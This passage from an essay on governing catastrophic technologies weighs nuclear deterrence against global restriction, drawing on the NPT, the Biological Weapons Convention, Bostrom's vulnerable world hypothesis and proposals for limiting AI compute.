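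Lewis makes a similar point about the Soviet Union, writing that American retaliation would have fallen mostly on "powerless and disaffected slaves" who obeyed their government out of fear. He thinks revenge on a democracy would be better aimed, since its citizens accept some responsibility for what it does, but it would still kill infants. A pluralist order lets communities govern themselves as they like, so many of the people under threat would live under rulers they could not remove. Even in a community that voted on everything, a few members might plan an attack in secret, as some did in the Rajneesh commune in Oregon.

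Scott Sagan wants to keep deterrence but stop threatening civilians. In *Just and Unjust Nuclear Deterrence*, he argues that dictators may care little about their people but do care about their armies, their power and their own lives, so others should threaten those. He would rule out attacks on civilians even in reply to an attack on one's own civilians. He would also forbid using nuclear weapons wherever conventional ones would work.

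This is much easier to justify to the baker and his daughter, but Sagan accepts that leaders who fear a sudden strike on themselves may become more dangerous. In a community of five thousand people, the council may also meet next door to the school. If neighbouring communities rely on the danger to the school to frighten the council, they cannot call the children's deaths a side effect. Sagan makes the same argument about any government that uses collateral damage to deter. Kenny, in *The Logic of Deterrence*, asks whether every threat strong enough to deter an aggressor would be immoral to carry out. Sagan and Lewis both think not, at least for large states with separate military targets.

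### Harm to third communities

Even if everyone in the attacking community shared the blame, retaliation could kill people elsewhere. Dworkin (1985), in *Nuclear Intentions*, points out that someone who holds all citizens responsible for their government's aggression still has to count foreigners harmed by fallout or nuclear winter as non-combatants. He also asks whether a man who may throw a grenade back at his attacker may throw it into the house of the attacker's neighbour.

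Governments have considered something similar. Sagan describes a secret war game under President Obama in which Russia fired a nuclear missile at a NATO base in the Baltic states. One group of officials chose a conventional strike on Russian forces. Another preferred nuclear strikes on military targets in Belarus, which had taken no part in the attack.

Bystanders have grounds for complaint even while deterrence succeeds, because they bear part of the risk. McMahan (1986) argues that for people in countries outside the conflict, nuclear war would have been worse than Soviet domination. They may still benefit if deterrence prevents a war that would have harmed them, but nobody has asked them whether that benefit is worth the risk.

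In the winter of 1939–40, Winston Churchill urged the British cabinet to mine the waters of neutral Norway, arguing that small nations should not tie Britain's hands while it fought for their freedom. The Norwegians had not agreed to the risk this would impose on them. In a world of fifty communities, any two that threatened each other with a contagious disease or heavy fallout would likewise be imposing a risk on the other forty-eight without their agreement.

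### Whether a right to leave helps

Nozick and Kukathas both want people to be free to leave their communities. This might seem to answer the complaint of members who had no say. An adult who dislikes her community's weapons could move away, so if she stays, perhaps she has accepted the danger.

In 1748, David Hume criticized this kind of reasoning by comparing it to telling a man who was carried aboard a ship asleep that he accepts the captain's authority because he is free to jump into the sea. If all fifty communities take part in mutual deterrence, anyone who leaves one can only move to another that is also a target. Leaving would help only if some communities stayed out of the system, were beyond the reach of the weapons and were willing to take people in.

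Staying in a community does not make somebody a fair target. A woman who lives on a flood plain has accepted a risk, but that does not give anyone permission to open the dam. Young children cannot leave by themselves, whatever rights they have.

A right to leave could make some retaliation less harmful. If the victims gave warning first, families could get out, and the retaliation might destroy only buildings and land. But the loss, *L*, is largest only if people are still there when the weapons arrive, and a council that expected everybody to escape might not fear the smaller loss enough to be deterred.

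### A threat never carried out and a restriction imposed every day

The best moral argument for deterrence is that it may harm none of the millions of people it threatens. A girl living under the threat can still go to school and grow old, and her parents can study and build what they like. Under global restriction, people who have done nothing wrong are harmed every day, as when inspectors close a laboratory that might never have hurt anyone and a scientist loses the work she trained for. If no one ever had to carry out the threats, deterrence could well leave people freer than restriction would.

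Nobody can know in advance whether a threat of retaliation will be carried out. If retaliation would kill a million innocent people and has a 1 per cent chance of happening each year, the expected toll is 10,000 deaths a year, and it would be hard to tell the victims that scientists' freedom was worth more. If the annual chance is one in a million, the expected toll is one death a year, and the case for scientists' freedom is much stronger. The record of nuclear deterrence is too short to show which figure is closer to the truth. Restriction would also have to reduce the danger in practice to justify the loss of freedom.

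Adding up expected deaths may not settle the question either. Dworkin notes that on some moral views an act is wrong if one cannot justify it to the people it harms. Inspectors can tell the scientist which work is too dangerous and why. Her neighbours can compensate her and let her reopen the laboratory if they turn out to be wrong, but nobody could compensate the girl or undo the mistake. Restriction also limits the scientist because of the danger in her own work, whereas the threat uses the girl to influence other people.

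The girl might still accept the threat if the only alternative were to leave her community defenceless, since the threat also protects her. She would have much less reason to accept it if restriction could protect her equally well.

Like mutual deterrence, restriction relies on threats, because some community may refuse to admit inspectors. If the others responded by starving or bombing everyone there, they would be holding innocent people hostage, as deterrence does. But they can often target the forbidden work itself, by cutting off its supplies, seizing its equipment or arresting those in charge. These measures can succeed without threatening innocent people.

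## How global restriction works and how far deterrence depends on it

To restrict a technology globally, the fifty communities have to agree on what to forbid, detect breaches and respond to them, for example by seizing dangerous equipment or arresting the people using it. NTI's *What Is Safeguards Effectiveness?* adds that detection has to be timely. Discovering that a neighbour has been building a bomb is little use if the bomb is already finished.

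### One treaty with inspectors and one without

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) took effect in 1970. It allows the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China to keep nuclear weapons, and every other member promises never to acquire any. In return, the five agreed to share peaceful nuclear technology and work towards disarmament. More than 190 countries have joined. India, Israel and Pakistan never did, and North Korea withdrew in 2003.

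Compliance with the treaty is fairly easy to check because a bomb needs material that inspectors can weigh. The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium as enough for one bomb. For two decades its inspectors mainly checked that governments' declarations were correct. Then the Gulf War exposed a secret Iraqi programme that may have been less than a year from a nuclear test, according to *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* from the American think tank CSIS. The agency began checking that declarations were also complete, and in 1997 it approved an Additional Protocol that gives inspectors wider access. The agency still largely missed the Syrian reactor that Israel bombed in 2007.

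The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 lets members keep microbes and toxins for peaceful work, such as making vaccines, but not for weapons, so no particular quantity proves a breach. The convention has no formal verification system (NTI). Members are encouraged to exchange information, and each uses its own resources to judge whether the others comply, according to UNIDIR (2023), the UN's disarmament research institute. Under Article VI, a member that suspects a breach may ask the UN Security Council to investigate (UNODA, *Biological Weapons Convention*). The Soviet Union had a veto in the council, even when the complaint was against it.

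The Soviet government founded Biopreparat, a civilian cover for its biological weapons programme, in 1973, a year after signing the Biological Weapons Convention (FAS's *Biopreparat*). Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* counts five military facilities and nearly 50 civilian institutes and factories working on the weapons. The programme breached the convention for nearly two decades, and FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* describes it as by far the largest that any country has run. America's nuclear arsenal did not prevent the breach, because Western governments knew too little about it to threaten the Soviet Union over it.

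Ken Alibek, a deputy director of Biopreparat, later said he had assumed that the Americans were cheating too. In December 1991 he toured their former weapons sites, found no sign of cheating, and defected the following year. Regular visits might have corrected that belief much earlier.

It is less certain that inspectors would have caught the Soviet Union. They would have found vaccine plants where most of the equipment had a plausible civilian use, and Iraq hid a nuclear programme from inspectors even though nuclear material can be weighed. The United States made a similar argument in 2001, when it rejected a draft verification agreement that it thought would miss cheats and expose commercial and defence secrets. But nearly fifty sites are harder to hide from people who can walk in and question the staff than from satellites.

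The lack of inspectors also makes it hard to clear a country that has been falsely accused. *The Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention Confronting False Allegations and Disinformation* (Zanders, 2023) describes how Russia, after invading Ukraine in 2022, used the convention's procedures to accuse Ukraine and the United States of running illegal laboratories in Ukraine. Most countries at the resulting meeting rejected the accusation, but the meeting needed consensus to reach a formal conclusion and didn't get it (*Russia's apoplexy over biological research*). The Security Council then voted down Russia's proposal for an investigation. Governments are still negotiating over verification. In August 2026 they had five negotiating days left to finish recommendations for a 2027 conference, according to NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026).

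Barnett describes a way to restrict AI by controlling chips and computing, which can be counted. States would forbid training runs above a set amount of computing, move all large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres, and track every new chip from the factory. They would also restrict research that would make the limit useless, perhaps by regularly interviewing researchers. If nobody trusted the monitoring, states could switch off their chips and let rivals' inspectors confirm that they were off.

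However, counting chips does not measure how dangerous an AI system is. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) contrast AI with two Soviet missiles that looked the same from outside, only one of which was banned. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. No comparable test can show that an AI system will be harmful.

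### How much of the slow spread the treaty explains

Nine countries have nuclear weapons, far fewer than Kennedy feared in 1963, although dozens could build them. No country has built a bomb while under the Non-Proliferation Treaty's inspections; North Korea left the treaty three years before its first test.

Sceptics reply that countries join the NPT because they don't want the bomb, so the treaty reflects their restraint but doesn't cause it. Statistical studies have not settled whether they are right. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* reports that six of thirteen studies associated the treaty with less proliferation, while the other seven found mixed results or no significant relationship.

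In the most careful attempt to measure the effect of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu in 2016 compared members with non-members that had seemed about equally likely to join. They estimated that a non-member has a 6.65 per cent chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year, and a member 1.14 per cent. If those rates held for ten years, about half the non-members would try at some point, but only 11 per cent of members. The comparison can't fully rule out that members wanted the bomb less to begin with, because governments that want one have good reason to hide it from researchers as well as inspectors.

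A better reason to think the treaty matters is that it can constrain later governments. If a government signs sincerely and then loses power to one that wants the bomb, the new rulers can't expel the inspectors without alarming other countries, and they can't easily build a bomb while the inspectors stay. Some governments have still sought nuclear weapons after signing, but Narang and Sagan find that all of them were personalist dictatorships, in which one ruler faces few checks. Such rulers want the bomb more than others do, but they tend to weaken the institutions they would need to build it.

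Threats explain some of the restraint too. Japan, Germany and South Korea have done without nuclear weapons partly because the United States promises to defend them with its own, and Narang and Sagan warn that they may reconsider if they stop believing that promise. During the Cold War, both superpowers also pressed their allies not to build nuclear weapons. The treaty probably slowed the spread, but nobody can say by how much. Without a superpower to protect or press them, fifty communities would have to rely more on a treaty.

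### Bostrom's vulnerable world

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, and some grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it.

Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, a piece of metal and a battery. A ban on physics research would only delay the discovery. Once the method was known, somebody would use it out of hatred, for extortion or from curiosity. If one person in a million would destroy a city regardless of the cost to themselves, the world contains about 8,000 such people. Bostrom concludes that deterrence would be inadequate even if every attacker were certain to be caught. In the deterrence condition,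 *L* is close to zero for people who disregard the cost to themselves.

His hypothesis is that continued technological progress will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of humanity, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. The default condition has three features:

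- States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing what almost everyone condemns.
- The world has no reliable way to solve problems that require states to cooperate against their own security interests.
- People's motives vary widely, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

A pluralist order has the second feature by design, and it would probably have more of the third than the present world does.

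Other black balls would tempt even ordinary rulers to attack. If submarines had been easy to track and missile launches hard to detect, each superpower would have had a strong reason to strike first. Domestic policing would not remove that incentive, so Bostrom wants a global authority that could forbid such weapons and inspect for them.

Against individuals, Bostrom thinks the general remedy is surveillance good enough to catch people while they are still preparing. In his most extreme illustration, the "High-tech Panopticon", everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, and software monitors the recordings and alerts an officer to anything suspicious. At $140 per person a year, this would cost less than 1 per cent of world output. Every state would have to take part, because one unwatched territory could ruin everyone. Bostrom compares a state that refused because it valued privacy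 to a failed state that shelters pirates. In a pluralist order, the same comparison would apply to any community founded to avoid surveillance.

Bostrom claims only that it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false. The powers he wants would cover only disputes that could end in devastation and acts that nearly everyone rejects. States would be free to differ about the rest, so the common rules could stay few. He worries that these powers would take years to build, while a dangerous discovery might come with only days of warning, so he suggests building the surveillance early and leaving most of it unused.

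### The case against stronger control

The economist Robin Hanson, in his reply *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, doubts that small groups are becoming more dangerous, because he has seen no data showing such a trend for guns, poisons, germs or computer hacking. He also warns against basing policy on extreme cases. The AI-assisted attacks of 2026 weaken his point about hacking, although none came near a catastrophe. His warning about extreme cases is harder to dismiss, because surveillance would certainly do harm and the black ball may not exist.

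One of those drawbacks is that monitoring would wrongly flag innocent people. If it flags one innocent person in 10,000, that is 800,000 people worldwide, or a hundred for each of the 8,000 real attackers. Bostrom expects that after the loss of a few great cities, the public would support locking up innocent people in that proportion. He is probably right, and that likely public support is a good reason to fear such a system.

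Governments also make this kind of mistake about one another. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, UN inspectors under Hans Blix had found no evidence of active programmes for weapons of mass destruction. The United States and its allies invaded anyway, responding wrongly to inspections that had worked.

Powerful members may also shape a restriction to suit themselves. The Arms Control Association's *The NPT at 50* notes that Argentina called the treaty "the disarmament of the disarmed". The five states that may keep their nuclear weapons under the treaty are also the five with a veto in the Security Council, which is supposed to deal with breaches. An authority strong enough to overrule all fifty communities would be even more tempting to capture. Bostrom himself warns that despots could use surveillance to prevent rebellion, or that a majority could use it to impose its beliefs on everyone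 else.

He also admits the damage might be permanent. A captured world government might never permit the experiments that would show people a better way to live. Nozick's filter would stop working everywhere at once, and nobody could leave. Even an unused surveillance system would be hard to dismantle and would tempt whoever took power next to use it.

But failing to restrict a technology can have permanent consequences too. Barnett classes a state's refusal to admit inspectors as reversible, and the release of a catastrophically dangerous AI model as almost impossible to reverse. This favours narrow bans that expire unless members renew them over general surveillance. Expiry dates are not a complete safeguard, though. The NPT originally had a 25-year term, but its members made it permanent in 1995.

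Milan Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, argues that harsh control could create the people it is meant to catch. He names the effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth, but a novel is weak evidence. Bostrom estimates that halving the number of people who want destruction would cut the risk from easily used weapons by only 5 or 10 per cent, because a handful of such people might be enough. By the same reasoning, a surveillance state that doubled their number would not add much to the risk, so the oppression itself is a stronger objection to such a state than the terrorism it might cause.

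Ćirković would rather map possible technologies in advance and find the dangerous ones before anyone builds them. He takes the idea from Karl Schroeder's novel *Lady of Mazes*, in which people live in communities of their choice and "tech locks" hold each one at its own level of technology. That arrangement would suit a pluralist very well. However, a good map of the most dangerous inventions would also guide anyone who wanted to make them. Bostrom describes the same dilemma for a physicist who discovers the easy bomb and can't persuade his colleagues to keep quiet without telling them why.

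### Restriction enforced by threats

The NPT can't enforce itself. Other states have to punish a state that cheats, with sanctions or by force, so the deterrence condition applies to breaking the treaty much as it does to launching an attack. Suppose a community values a secret bomb at 20 and would lose 50 from sanctions, which its neighbours would impose 80 per cent of the time if they found out. If the chance of discovery is 30 per cent, the expected loss from cheating is 12, so cheating is worthwhile. If inspections raise that chance to 70 per cent, the expected loss rises to 28, which is more than the bomb is worth to the community.

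These threats have some advantages over the threat of massive retaliation. They apply before anyone has died. Inspectors who find a forbidden laboratory usually know whose it is. The penalty can also be small enough for everyone to believe it would be imposed, and the neighbours can lift it if they were wrong.

Threats of force against a weapons programme bring back the danger of preventive war. The United States and Israel bombed Iran while it was still a member of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. On 9 September 2026, the IAEA voted to refer Iran to the Security Council. The Chinese news agency Xinhua reported that on 12 November Iran's Assembly of Experts, the body of clerics that chooses the supreme leader, urged the authorities to consider leaving the treaty and to build "necessary" deterrent power (刁 and 沙达提, *伊朗专家会议呼吁审议退出《不扩散核武器条约》*, 2026). Members of parliament were also debating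 withdrawal (Euronews, *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT*, 2026).

North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and nobody bombed it. It already had artillery within range of Seoul and now has nuclear weapons as well. An Iranian leader could reasonably conclude that a bomb would protect Iran better than membership. A community that can deter attack can also deter others from enforcing a ban, so restriction works best on those too weak to resist. It is much easier to impose before communities arm themselves.

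### Deterrence supported by common rules

Waltz's argument already depends partly on restriction, because he assumes that nuclear weapons spread slowly, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty is probably one reason they have. Narang and Sagan add that the small number of nuclear states made the arsenals easier to manage and reduced the risk of accidents and deliberate use.

The superpowers also found that deterrence worked better with agreed limits. Fujimoto and Benz describe how each side's search for an advantage, through more warheads and better defences, made the balance less stable until the two began to negotiate. The superpowers' 1972 treaty on missile defence was meant to keep both countries vulnerable, so that neither could strike first and then block the retaliation. New START, which limited American and Russian warheads, expired in February 2026.

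Other rules exist to prevent misunderstandings. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis showed how slowly their messages travelled. India and Pakistan agreed in 2005 to warn each other before testing ballistic missiles, because an unannounced test might look like an attack. That agreement does not cover cruise missiles like the one India accidentally fired into Pakistan in 2022. Fifty communities would need 1,225 hotlines to connect every pair, or one exchange that they all trusted.

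Deterrence also needs rules about custody, since threatening a government does little to stop someone who has stolen its weapons. In 2004 the Security Council ordered every state to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and other private groups. Attribution needs rules too. The UN secretary-general can send experts to investigate a suspected chemical or biological attack, but they need the host government's permission to enter. Reliable attribution in a pluralist order would require removing each community's right to refuse entry.

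Rules like these are easier to agree on than a ban, because even enemies benefit from avoiding an accidental war. But together they still make up a fair amount of common government, and even a community that wants no contact with outsiders would have to accept them.

### Mixed arrangements

Since restriction and deterrence already depend on each other, the communities could combine them deliberately. Four combinations show how much authority this might take.

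| Arrangement | What communities keep | What common bodies must be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| Deter deliberate attacks, but ban whatever spreads by itself | Weapons whose effects stay roughly where someone aims them | Classify new technologies, enter any laboratory and destroy forbidden stocks |
| Control a few essential supplies | Any technology that can do without them | License suppliers, trace orders and cut off buyers |
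| Let a few communities hold deterrents and protect the rest | Self-government, but mostly no catastrophic weapons | Inspect the unarmed and hold the armed to their promises |
| Give one common body the only arsenal | Self-government, but no catastrophic weapons | Disarm everyone and defeat any community that rearms |

A ban on whatever spreads by itself fits Nozick's principle, because such things can do harm without anyone choosing it. The world has roughly this arrangement now, with nuclear deterrence alongside a ban on biological weapons. But it is hard to decide what to ban, because vaccine makers have to grow dangerous microbes, and some gene drives spread for a few generations and then stop. Whoever classifies technologies would have to study designs that communities may want to keep secret. Communities would also keep their other weapons, which they could use to keep inspectors out.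 Other communities would then have to enforce the ban mostly through embargoes, which hurt a self-sufficient community less than one that trades.

Controlling supplies is the least intrusive form of restriction. Bostrom suggests that a few closely watched companies could make DNA to order, so that nobody else would need to own the machines. Barnett notes that a few factories make nearly all advanced AI chips. Inspectors could concentrate on these companies and factories and leave most people alone. This works only while the ingredient is scarce, and it would be useless against a bomb that needed only glass, metal and a battery. It also gives power to whichever communities have the factories. Governments already disagree about this under the Biological Weapons Convention, where some want easier access to materials for peaceful research and others insist on their right to refuse it.

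If a few armed communities protected the rest, the arrangement would resemble today's nuclear order. Unarmed communities would have to trust their protectors, as Japan and South Korea do now, and would have little say if a protector made its protection conditional on obedience.

Bostrom mentions the last arrangement in one sentence, proposing that a global institution might keep nuclear weapons in case some state tried to rearm. The institution would hold all the weapons and use deterrence to enforce the restriction. This would remove the 1,225 pairs of armed communities, but the communities would have no means of resisting the institution if somebody took control of it.

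Mutual Assured AI Malfunction combines deterrence and restriction in another way. Rivals enforce a limit by sabotage, so they need no common body, but each judges for itself when another has exceeded the limit.

The communities could reduce the danger of capture by dividing the work. One body might classify technologies and another carry out inspections, while penalties might require the votes of, say, two-thirds of the communities. No single member could then block action, as any of the five permanent members of the Security Council can, and a false accuser would have to convince more than thirty others. But thirty-four communities may take weeks to agree, and an escaped pathogen would spread while they deliberated. Inspectors would therefore need the power to close a laboratory at once, subject to a later vote, and its owners would need a right to compensation if the vote overturned the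 closure.
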